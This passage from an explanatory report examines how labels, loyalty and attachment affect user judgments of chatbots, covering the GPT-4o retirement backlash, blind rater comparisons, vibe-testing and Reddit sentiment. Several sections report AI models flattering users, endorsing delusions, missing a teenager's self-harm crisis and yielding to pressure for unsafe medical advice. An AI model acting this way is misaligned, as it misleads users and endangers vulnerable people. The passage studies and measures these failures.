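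Depending on their group, participants read that the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group received no information about the author. In reality, people had written all the comments with the help of AI.

Participants rated the logic of comments containing a fallacy on a five-point scale. The average was 3.35 when they believed a human had written the comments and 3.37 when they believed a human had written them with AI assistance, but only 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. The labels that credited a human therefore seem to have made people overlook poor reasoning.

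Participants in the two groups with the higher ratings also spent less time on the comments, about 25 minutes compared with 28 in the other groups. They may have read less carefully because they trusted the writer. A chatbot user who has learned to rely on one company's models could likewise skim an answer and miss a flaw that she would have caught in a rival's.

This result may not apply to brands, for two reasons. People may see a much bigger difference between a human and a machine than between two companies' chatbots. The low ratings without a label are also puzzling, because readers would presumably assume that a person had written an ordinary news comment. If believing that a human wrote the comments made their fallacies more convincing, the unlabelled comments should have been more convincing too. Perhaps explicitly stating that a human wrote them had its own effect.

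*Label Effects* (2026) reports that people trusted the same content more when a label attributed it to a human rather than to AI. Their eye movements indicated that they relied heavily on the label. AI judges behaved similarly.

### Whether loyalty caused any of these effects

The capability experiment was not designed to measure loyalty. It compared descriptions within one company's range, so a devoted Claude user would have read about either a Claude model or a GPT model, but never about a Claude model under OpenAI's name. The researchers found no reliable difference in how people responded to the descriptions based on how often they used chatbots or how comfortable they felt with AI. However, frequent use is not the same as attachment, and with 162 participants the researchers could have detected only a fairly large difference. They also acknowledge that they did not ask participants what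 they already thought of the particular models.

The experiment also did not measure honesty or sycophancy. The closest item on the intelligence questionnaire ran from "irresponsible" to "responsible". Participants had little opportunity to notice dishonesty in the tasks, and one task even rewarded invention. In that task, participants wrote job applications for a fictional J. Doe, and a top-scoring entry included made-up sales figures and customer retention rates.

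The six models are also old by current standards, and people may find it harder or easier to notice differences between newer ones. In addition, the researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. A correction would matter little for the gap in perceived intelligence before use (p = 0.0009), but it might have made the gap in expected usefulness (p = 0.029) non-significant.

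Finally, everyone did the tasks in the same order, ending with the letters. The description influenced participants most on that task, perhaps because the task was the most open-ended or because the description's influence had grown over the session. An experiment that varied the order could separate these explanations.

The experiment on nationality came closer to testing loyalty, because participants completed a questionnaire on collective narcissism, an inflated belief in the greatness of one's group combined with sensitivity to criticism of it. If loyalty to the United States had caused the distrust of the Chinese model, people with high scores should have penalised the model more than people with low scores did. They did not, and the equivalence test ruled out all but a small difference. This is evidence against loyalty as the cause, but collective narcissism is an unusually defensive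 form of attachment, and many people love their country without it. The experiment could not have measured loyalty to a product, because nobody had used DiscoveryAI or ZhengheAI before.

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 adults in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Between February and April 2025, respondents rated DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT by answering the same questions on a five-point scale.

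DeepSeek's clearest advantage was in affective (emotional) trust. The questions come close to measuring attachment, since they covered whether respondents would share their feelings with the chatbot and whether they would be upset if the service stopped for a while. DeepSeek averaged 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. For cognitive trust (competence and reliability), the averages were 3.58 and 3.50, a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations.

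DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT depended on how much respondents trusted China's government and its handling of AI. Among those with high trust, DeepSeek led by 0.43 points in affective trust and 0.19 in cognitive trust. Among those with low trust, DeepSeek led by 0.09 points in affective trust, and ChatGPT led by 0.02 in cognitive trust. A general habit of giving high scores cannot explain this pattern, because each person rated both products.

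We would expect this pattern if loyalty to national institutions extended to a domestic chatbot, but the survey cannot show that it did, because respondents rated two different products rather than one product under two names. DeepSeek may have written better Chinese or understood local matters better, and it was easier to reach, since people in mainland China often need special software to use ChatGPT. People who trust the government may also have used DeepSeek more and learned to get better answers from it. Huang and colleagues asked how often respondents used each chatbot but do not list this among the factors they controlled for.

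The questionnaire may have contributed to the result. In the published version, respondents answer eight questions about the government and the Communist Party before rating their trust in DeepSeek and then ChatGPT. Thinking about the government first could make respondents more aware of DeepSeek's connection to China. The questions on affective trust also cover whether the chatbot's replies are empathetic, so a higher score could accurately reflect warmer replies. None of the questions covers whether either chatbot tells the truth or flatters its users.

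### Which outcomes changed with the label

The experiments that varied a label at random can show what the label caused, and they point to a fairly consistent difference between outcomes.

| What the researchers varied | Outcomes that changed | Outcomes with no clear change |
|---|---|---|
| A model's described capability | Perceived intelligence; expected usefulness; style of prompting | Quality of the finished work |
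| A model's described nationality (Liu and colleagues) | Human-like trust before the conversation | Functionality trust; rated objectivity; persuasion |
| Expectations about suggestions of equal quality (Sun and colleagues) | Ratings of the suggestions | None reported |
| The described author of a comment (Nahar and colleagues) | Rated logic of flawed comments; trust in the commenter | Rated logic of sound comments |

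Labels changed what people said about a model's intelligence and sincerity, especially before they had used it. The labels had no clear effect on the quality of the work people produced with the model or on how much its arguments changed their minds. Those outcomes depend heavily on what the model writes, which was the same under either label.

A judgment of honesty could resemble either kind of outcome. A user who cannot check a painter's birth date may rely on the company's reputation, as people did when they rated the sincerity of a model they had never used. The label should matter less when she judges whether the bakery reply was too flattering, because she can read all of it. But raters could also read the flawed comments, and a label still changed their ratings by almost a point out of five.

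## GPT-4o: what loyal users said, what blinded raters chose and what tests found

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, and thousands of users protested. Many described an attachment to GPT-4o that nobody could have felt for the invented chatbots DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI. These users were loyal to a particular model, and many were furious with OpenAI. Because OpenAI made both models, loyalty to the company does not explain why someone preferred one to the other.

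### The replacement and the protest

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that Reddit's ChatGPT forum filled with complaints from users who had lost a way of working or felt they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to AI models seemed "different and stronger" than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

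People who selected the restored model did not always get it. According to Wu, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A user who judged GPT-4o that autumn by the replies she got when she was distressed may have been judging a different model.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. The company said newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people. If OpenAI's total included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the 0.1% figure understates how popular the model was among those who could.

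OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although business customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers kept access through OpenAI's programming interface (API), but that access will end in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The protest continued under the hashtag #Keep4o. In October 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were asking OpenAI to release the trained model so that others could run it.

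### What the protesters said they had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, for example by mourning GPT-4o as a friend. About 13% expressed reliance on the model as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6% expressed both.

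The 13% figure overstates how many people wrote about lost work. Most of the posts it counts seem to come from the theme "personal relevance", which covers feeling confident, validated and understood. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, mentioned productivity or the automation of tasks. But the 27% figure for attachment may be too low. Lai's codebook also counts treating the model as more than a tool as a relationship theme, and that theme alone appears in 33% of posts, so the 27% must rest on a narrower definition.

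Other users objected mainly to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai used lists of words and phrases to test whether such complaints went together with claims about users' rights. Posts that explicitly stated the loss of choice used the language of rights about twice as often as other posts (31% compared with 15%). The whole difference came from 31 posts with strong words such as "forced", and about half of those posts mentioned rights. The word lists may account for some of the difference, because the strong wording includes "removed without consent" and the rights language includes "consent".

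The lists also missed most of the complaints that human readers recognised. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers found an explicit complaint about lost choice in about 23% of posts. These complaints were therefore nearly as common as attachment was on Lai's narrower count, and both were much more common than complaints about lost productivity.

These percentages describe a small group of committed people. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, sorted 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but did not test that explanation. The discussion may have attracted different kinds of users in each language. In both languages, few people compared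 the models' performance, which was the main subject of only six of the 150 posts.

Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count toward at most two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
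|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The manner and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to classify the posts. In an early check, a person independently classified 200 of them and agreed moderately to substantially with the majority classification from five AI models. Better classification could change the order of the top few reasons, but probably no single reason dominated.

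Among users' posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o.

We can learn different things about GPT-4o from each kind of complaint. A user who is angry about losing the choice of models may have no opinion on which is better. A user who misses the manner of GPT-4o's replies is describing something that strangers can check by reading them. When a user says that only GPT-4o understood her, we can't tell from her post alone whether the model was unusually perceptive or her affection raised her opinion of its understanding through the halo effect.

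The posts are an even poorer guide to honesty. Neither Lai nor Wu had a separate category for whether GPT-4o told the truth. Wu's category for trust also includes emotional support and a sense of safety, so a user who wrote that she trusted GPT-4o may have meant that it was kind to her. Many users were explicitly judging something other than competence. One user Lai quotes wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

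### What raters chose without the names

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran and funded a double-blind comparison of the two models after the protest began. It has a commercial reason to show that human raters notice things automated tests miss, but no obvious reason to favour either model.

Surge paid 490 raters for 850 conversations. In each one, the rater wrote a prompt on a personal topic, such as a sensitive decision or something they wanted to vent about. Both models answered, and the rater saw the answers in random order, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The rater then marked problems with each answer, including any with its emotional intelligence or sycophancy, explained the marks in writing, and said which answer was better. The raters spent 750 hours in total, or about 53 minutes per conversation.

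Raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated the other 9% a tie. Surge concluded that raters showed "a clear preference" for GPT-4o, but the lead is too small to support that. If raters had no overall preference, a gap this wide would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

Raters who didn't know the models' names still preferred GPT-4o in about 400 conversations, and some gave specific reasons. One wrote that it felt like "talking to a friend who intuited my emotional state". Others found GPT-5 stiff, or objected when it answered a complaint with bullet points. Raters thought more than half of each model's answers sounded robotic, but clearly fewer of GPT-4o's did. Protesters who said GPT-4o had a warmer manner were describing a real difference between the models.

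Loyalty may still have strengthened users' preference for GPT-4o. Surge never showed raters the models' names, so it could not have detected any effect of the names on their choices. It also did not select raters for loyalty to GPT-4o.

The blinding may also have failed for some raters. GPT-4o wrote casually and used many emojis, and Surge did not remove these features. A regular ChatGPT user could probably have recognised them, especially in August 2025, when people were arguing about this difference between the models. Surge does not report asking raters to guess which model was which, so it is unknown how often they recognised GPT-4o.

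The two models differed more clearly on sycophancy. Raters marked at least a minor problem in 9% of GPT-4o's answers (about 77) and 2% of GPT-5's (about 17). GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to it in April 2025, so raters who saw its name might have found flattery because they expected it. Hiding the names removed that cue, unless raters recognised the model from its style.

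In one conversation, a user complained about having no success with dating. GPT-4o briefly suggested looking for a pattern but mostly offered reassurance, including "you're worthy of love, just as you are". GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. The rater preferred GPT-5 and called GPT-4o's answer slightly sycophantic, while Surge called it "terrible advice". A different rater might have liked the reassurance and marked no problem, and one who disliked emojis might have marked a merely friendly answer as sycophantic. The 9% therefore measures the sycophancy that raters noticed and minded, which may be higher or lower than the true rate.

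VentureBeat reports figures from OpenAI that are consistent with this, with sycophantic replies falling from 14.5% to under 6% in the newer model. Surge's raters also marked problems with truthfulness, but the company does not cover them when it discusses its results. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about flattery but very little about whether either model told the truth.

### The public voting site

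During the dispute, an anonymous developer built a website where anyone could take a similar test. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two unlabelled answers in each, and then learned which model they had preferred overall. The prompts ranged from creative writing to technical problems.

A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media said they had preferred GPT-5. This does not contradict Surge's result, because people chose whether to post. A #Keep4o supporter who chose GPT-5 might have kept quiet, or might have posted because the result was surprising. VentureBeat does not say how many results it saw, and even a count would not show what everyone else had chosen.

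A short test is also a poor guide to one person's taste. Someone who votes at random for five rounds has a 37.5% chance of choosing the same model at least four times, and could easily mistake that for a real preference. Over 20 rounds, the chance of an equally lopsided result, at least 16 votes for either model, is about 1%.

Surge tested the models in their usual style, so its raters might have recognised them. The website's developer took more care to prevent this and told both models to write short answers without formatting, because it was otherwise "too easy to see which one is which". But visitors then judged a plainer style than they were used to, and length and layout were part of what people were arguing about. VentureBeat reports that people who used AI for emotional support or creative work often still favoured GPT-4o for its "warmer, more expansive style", and an instruction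 to be brief would remove some of that.

The different prompts may matter as much as the different styles. Surge asked for personal topics and excluded science and advanced reasoning. The website's technical questions may have resembled those excluded topics. Someone could reasonably prefer GPT-5 for debugging a program and GPT-4o for talking about a bad day.

### How the models responded to people in distress

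*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. In each, a fictional user sent ten scripted messages, starting with a disclosure, then asking for advice and testing the model's boundaries. The researchers ran every scenario five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, collecting 2,100 replies.

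An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10, given the conversation so far. "Crisis detection" measured whether the model recognised signs of danger and responded to them. "Advice safety" measured whether it avoided harmful advice and left medical questions to professionals.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
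| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |

The gaps in some scenarios were much larger than the averages suggest. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis-detection score averaged 3.6 at the second and third messages, and in two of the five runs the model failed to recognise the danger at that stage. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another scenario, a lonely retired person grew dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the first message to 4 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10.

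GPT-4o did better on advice. In a scenario about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 for advice safety, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. When a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, all three models sometimes gave way, but GPT-4o had the highest average. Models lost points for answering questions that belong with a professional, so a sensible answer could score lower if it went too far into medical territory.

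The results only partly support either side's account of GPT-4o. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had called it "an insufficiently aligned model" (one that does not reliably behave as it should) and hoped it would die soon. Its performance in the self-harm scenario supports that criticism, but its caution about medical advice does not. Supporters who had found it safe to talk to could cite the advice scores, but it sometimes missed a crisis.

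Several features of the study limit what these scores show about the dispute. Keeman and Keeman tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, a year before the protest. They compared it with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, not with the full GPT-5 model that Surge's raters evaluated. They included o4-mini because of a configuration error and kept the results.

The AI judge's scores also need checking, because nobody had compared them with those of human clinicians. The first author founded Keido Labs, which develops and operates the judge. The paper discloses this, and Keeman and Keeman say they had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy, which it did not. They also cite evidence that apologetic wording can change which answer an AI judge rates as safer. If the newer models mention helplines more readily, the judge might reward that wording even when their replies show no better understanding of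 the user's situation.

Other tests found that GPT-4o handled vulnerable users worse than later models did. In *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures behaviour linked to delusions, GPT-4o scored 36.7 for endorsing a user's delusion, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.4. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested compact models with messages that resembled mental health crises, and found that gpt-5-nano was less likely than gpt-4o-mini to give harmful responses. Users were not arguing about these compact models, so the results for them support the general trend but not any particular score.

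*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 using long conversations with a simulated user. A research assistant wrote that one set of GPT-4o transcripts contained "the most severe sycophancy I have seen so far on this project". GPT-5 had the problem too. In another note, a research assistant described it reinforcing delusions in the first few turns and offering more help later. Some notes name the models, so the research assistants evidently knew which one they were reading about, and GPT-4o's reputation could have influenced their descriptions.

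A loyal user would have had little opportunity to learn any of this from her own conversations. She might have talked to GPT-4o every evening about work and family without ever giving it a crisis to detect. Keeman and Keeman point out that a user in danger may not be able to judge whether the model responded well. She could judge its warmth fairly and still not know how it would respond to a suicidal teenager. Loyalty would bias her judgment only if she saw the test results and dismissed them more readily than she would for another model.

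### Why the studies disagree about emotional quality

Surge's raters sometimes found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent than GPT-5. Keeman and Keeman found no significant difference in empathy and concluded that users were wrong about what they had lost. The study's small size probably does not explain this result because, given the average scores and their spread, GPT-4o is unlikely to lead GPT-5-mini by much more than a tenth of a point on the empathy scale. It is less clear whether the scale measures what users missed.

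Keeman and Keeman may have removed the difference between the three models by telling them all to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations", which they regarded as a minimal, neutral prompt. The protesters were complaining that GPT-5 was cold when nobody had asked it to be warm. A model that is colder by default can seem as warm as another when both are told to be warm.

The studies also used different versions of GPT-4o. Surge compared chatgpt-4o-latest, which Wu identifies as the API counterpart of the model then in ChatGPT, with gpt-5-chat-latest. Keeman and Keeman used an earlier version, and OpenAI could have made GPT-4o warmer in the year that followed. Neither study reproduced the months of shared history that some users valued, because Surge's raters started with new prompts and Keeman and Keeman used fictional users.

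The judges also had different tasks. Surge's raters read answers to their own problems side by side, which makes small differences in tone easy to notice. The AI judge scored scripted conversations one reply at a time. It gave all three models a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for one to stand out.

People may also mean something different by empathy. Keeman and Keeman based their definition on clinical psychology and looked for replies that recognised and validated the user's feelings. They cite Welivita and Pu, who found that people rated GPT-4's responses as more empathetic than human ones, although GPT-4's relied on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. Some of the warmth that Surge's raters liked in GPT-4o could have been of this kind. Individual tastes vary too. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven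 people compared 20 pairs of outputs. One chose GPT-5 over GPT-4o for empathy in half the pairs, and another did so in 90%.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that a few exceptionally perceptive replies may have given GPT-4o a lasting reputation for empathy. Its scores varied more from one conversation to the next, and people tend to remember the best moments of an experience better than the average ones. The evidence for this is thin. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's empathy scores was 0.73, only slightly larger than GPT-5-mini's 0.63, and o4-mini's was 0.81, yet users did not mount a similar campaign for o4-mini. The researchers reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is plausible, but they did not measure what anyone remembered. The instruction to be warm is a simpler explanation, and they could test it by deleting that instruction and running the same 14 scenarios again.

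## How forum users and practitioners judge models informally

Most people who argue about chatbots online usually rely on vibe-testing, without scripted scenarios or paid raters, and sometimes post the results. Itzhak and colleagues studied this practice by surveying people about it and collecting comparisons people had published.

### How people vibe-test a model

The 51 survey respondents were volunteers recruited through sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly all had a technical background and 92% used AI tools daily, so their answers describe practitioners better than they describe the general public. Most (82%) said they had vibe-tested a model.

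The 40 reports in the collection are 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and give a subjective judgment. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract and label the individual tests, then checked the results. They picked the reports for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of tests people run but not how common each kind is.

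Testers adapt what they ask and how they judge the answer. They may describe a real project, set strict format rules, or leave a request vague on purpose to see whether the model asks for clarification. They then judge whether the answer is correct, easy to follow, and usable in their own work.

| Step | Common practice | Is the model's name usually in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | 74% use tasks from their own work; 51% improvise | Yes, unless the tester fixes the prompts before choosing the models |
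| Reading the answers | 65% compare different models' outputs | Yes, except on a site that hides the names |
| Judging the answers | 92% look for correctness, 59% for clarity, 33% for tone | Yes |
| Repeating a prompt | 39% do this to check consistency | Yes |
| Publishing a comparison | All 40 collected reports name a model | Yes |

Itzhak and colleagues did not ask respondents whether they hid the models' names. The last column describes the default when someone opens each chatbot in its own app.

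When testers improvise prompts and know which model is answering, loyalty can easily bias their judgments. A tester can stop after one good answer from her favourite model but keep trying prompts on its rival until it gives a bad one. Using a consistent set of prompts would make this harder, but only 10% of survey respondents said they did so. The survey did not measure whether people favour a model in this way.

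Vibe-testers also pay little direct attention to honesty. Their most popular criterion was correctness, which is not the same thing. The researchers' list of criteria includes "trustworthiness", which covers safe behaviour and appropriate refusals, but has no entry for flattery. It also includes "friction", meaning that a model resists what the user wants, and one typical complaint under that heading is that the model "kept insisting". A model could therefore lose marks for rightly refusing to accept a user's mistake.

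### How prompts and criteria changed the winner

Itzhak and colleagues then imitated vibe-testing with four invented users, ranging from a beginner who wanted clear explanations to an advanced developer who wanted concise code. They took 100 programming problems from a standard benchmark and had an AI model rewrite each one as each user might ask it. AI judges decided which of two models' answers suited the user better, but an answer that passed the problem's automatic tests beat one that failed.

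Changing only the criteria could reverse the result. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, in 91% of comparisons judged for the advanced developer but only 3% of those judged for the beginner. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while the smaller model explained its code like a tutor.

GPT-5.1's win rate also depended on the prompts, rising from 3% to 77% when the beginner's prompts asked for the explanations she wanted. With neutral rewording it was only 6%, so the change probably came from the added details about the user and her needs. Someone who has used GPT-5.1 for a year may have learned to ask for explanations, and so may get better answers than a newcomer. She would then sincerely recommend it to people who would not get the same results.

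The evidence for the effect of prompts is weaker than it appears from these figures. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgments, with the answers labelled only A and B. The students agreed with one another 94% of the time on the original problems but only 40% of the time on the personalised prompts. Their agreement with the AI judges fell from 89% to 50%. Several said they had skimmed the longest answers. Itzhak and colleagues call the check on personalised prompts inconclusive and acknowledge that the AI judges may have had systematic preferences of their own.

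The experiments also covered only coding, where a program can test whether an answer works. Users' criteria could matter even more where no such test exists.

### Complaints in a product's own community

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) examined informal judgments on a much larger scale. They collected 668,063 posts made in 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025 to see how opinions changed when companies released new models.

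An AI model classified posts that mentioned a single model or chatbot as positive, neutral or negative towards it. Its instructions were to rely on explicit statements and to treat news, questions and requests for help as neutral unless the writer also expressed an opinion. Overall, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

To check the classifier, three people independently labelled 150 posts, and its labels matched the majority's for 82% of them. It found nearly all the negative posts but also labelled some neutral ones negative. The reported accuracy figures imply that it labelled about 51 posts negative, compared with 42 for the human majority, so the 38% may be somewhat too high.

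For most companies, posts about their models come mainly from one community. The ChatGPT community supplied 86% of the posts about OpenAI's models, the ClaudeAI community 86% of those about Anthropic's, and the grok community 91% of those about xAI's. Posts about Google's models were more spread out, with two communities supplying about 36% each.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Anthropic's home community was harsher on the company than outsiders were. They checked this because Anthropic's models had a better reception than most, and a home community that excused their faults could have explained that reception.

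| Where people posted about Anthropic's models | Posts | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-centred communities | 17,559 | 25.1% | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| All other communities in the study | 1,342 | 27.0% | 44.3% | 28.7% |

The gap of eight percentage points in negative posts would be too large to be chance if the posts were independent. They are not fully independent, because the same people post repeatedly and complaints arrive in bursts. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that a product's community simply defends it.

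One likely explanation is that people visit a product's community when something breaks. A customer whose chatbot works well has little reason to post, but she may look for help after it stops halfway through a task. People elsewhere may be more likely to mention Claude in passing or share news about it, which would fit the higher share of neutral posts there.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model shows how strongly faults can affect sentiment. Posts that discussed only DeepSeek rose from 119 in the 25 days before the release to 2,253 in the 25 days from launch, and the negative share rose by 16 percentage points. Many of the new posts described errors and downtime, as a large new audience tried and failed to access the service. Others praised the model's engineering.

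Members of Claude's communities probably also use it more than outsiders do, so they encounter more of its faults and reach its usage limits more often. Some may be harsher because they are loyal, like the committed customers who reacted worse than others to serious product recalls. The dates of the posts could also matter, because negative sentiment about Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, and the comparison between communities covers the whole period without matching posts by date. If outsiders wrote a larger share of their posts in the later months, they would seem less negative even if the two groups agreed at any given time.

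The researchers did not measure anyone's loyalty. Someone who joins a Claude community may love the product, need it for work or be about to cancel. The result therefore cannot show whether loyal members judge Claude's answers more gently than they would judge the same answers from a rival.

### Why sentiment is not a measure of honesty

Users can be angry with a chatbot that has told them nothing false. After OpenAI announced GPT-4o, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19 percentage points. According to Rahimzadeh and colleagues, the main complaint was that OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that people could not yet use. That may be a fair criticism of the company's publicity, but it is not evidence of whether GPT-4o told the truth.

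Even posts about trust often concern something other than honesty. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also sorted posts by theme. Their "Trust & Reliability" theme covers errors, inconsistencies and downtime that reduce a user's trust, while another theme groups invented facts with bias and a general loss of trust. A service that is often offline could score badly on the first theme even if its model is honest, and a model that flatters its users could attract mostly positive posts.

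Sentiment also depends on what people want from a product. The most favourable change in the study followed the release of Claude 4, when the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 percentage points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the drop to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which became generally available at the same time. Programmers had good reason to be pleased, but their posts do not show whether Claude had become more willing to admit what it did not know.

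### When the complaints were right

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, confirms that three faults in the company's systems had intermittently degraded the answers.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong servers. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. A third, introduced at about the same time, sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options.

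Users gave contradictory accounts because they received different service. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send her follow-up messages there too, so one user could have a bad week while another noticed nothing. A satisfied user could therefore describe his own experience accurately and still be wrong to tell a dissatisfied user that she was imagining the problem.

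Anthropic did not detect the faults promptly with its own evaluations. It explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so test scores barely reflected the problem, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The first complaints also looked like normal variation in user feedback. The company opened the investigation that found the faults only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Users' examples then helped engineers isolate the faults.

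Users were less reliable about the cause. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that some expected Anthropic to secretly weaken its new Claude 4.1 models, and one advised others at release to save screenshots as proof. Anthropic says that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and that these faults alone caused the problems users had reported. This is the company's own account, but the faults it describes are enough to explain many of the complaints. New weekly usage limits also angered users in the same weeks, so a count of negative posts would mix complaints about degraded answers with complaints about the limits.

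Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* similarly traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in its products. The company reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, which saved time but made it seem less intelligent. A bug then made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions, making it forgetful and repetitive. An instruction to write shorter answers also made its coding worse, with a 3% drop on one evaluation.

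At first, neither Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code themselves, nor the company's evaluations reproduced the reported problems. Anthropic says it could find and fix them because users sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that the many complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not to blame. Users who wrote that Claude Code had become worse were therefore right, but any who wrote that Anthropic had switched to a weaker model were wrong about the cause.

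### When standards rise and the model stays the same

People can also become less satisfied with a model that has not changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and see the models' names only after voting. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad.

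The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, the monthly rise was still 1.63 points. It was 1.30 points even for easy prompts in English. The public data do not include the text of the prompts, so people may have started to ask harder questions in ways the difficulty labels missed, which could account for part of the rise.

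A change in who was voting does not explain the rise either. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month when each voter was compared with their own earlier votes. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

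Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved. Voters may have demanded better answers or looked more closely for mistakes, and the data cannot distinguish between the two. Loyalty is an unlikely cause, because voters did not know which models they were judging.

Nobody asked the voters whether a particular model had declined, so the study does not directly measure false complaints. But someone who uses an unchanged chatbot for a year may undergo the same shift in standards and blame the product. The rate of change from 2023 and 2024 may not apply now, because it depends on how quickly models improve and how many of them people try.

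Direct comparisons were much steadier. Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Rising standards therefore seem to distort judgments of whether a model is bad much more than judgments of which answer is better. A user who suspects a decline can partly guard against this distortion by rerunning an old prompt and comparing the new answer with a saved one, ideally without knowing which is which.

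### Noticing a fault and comparing rivals

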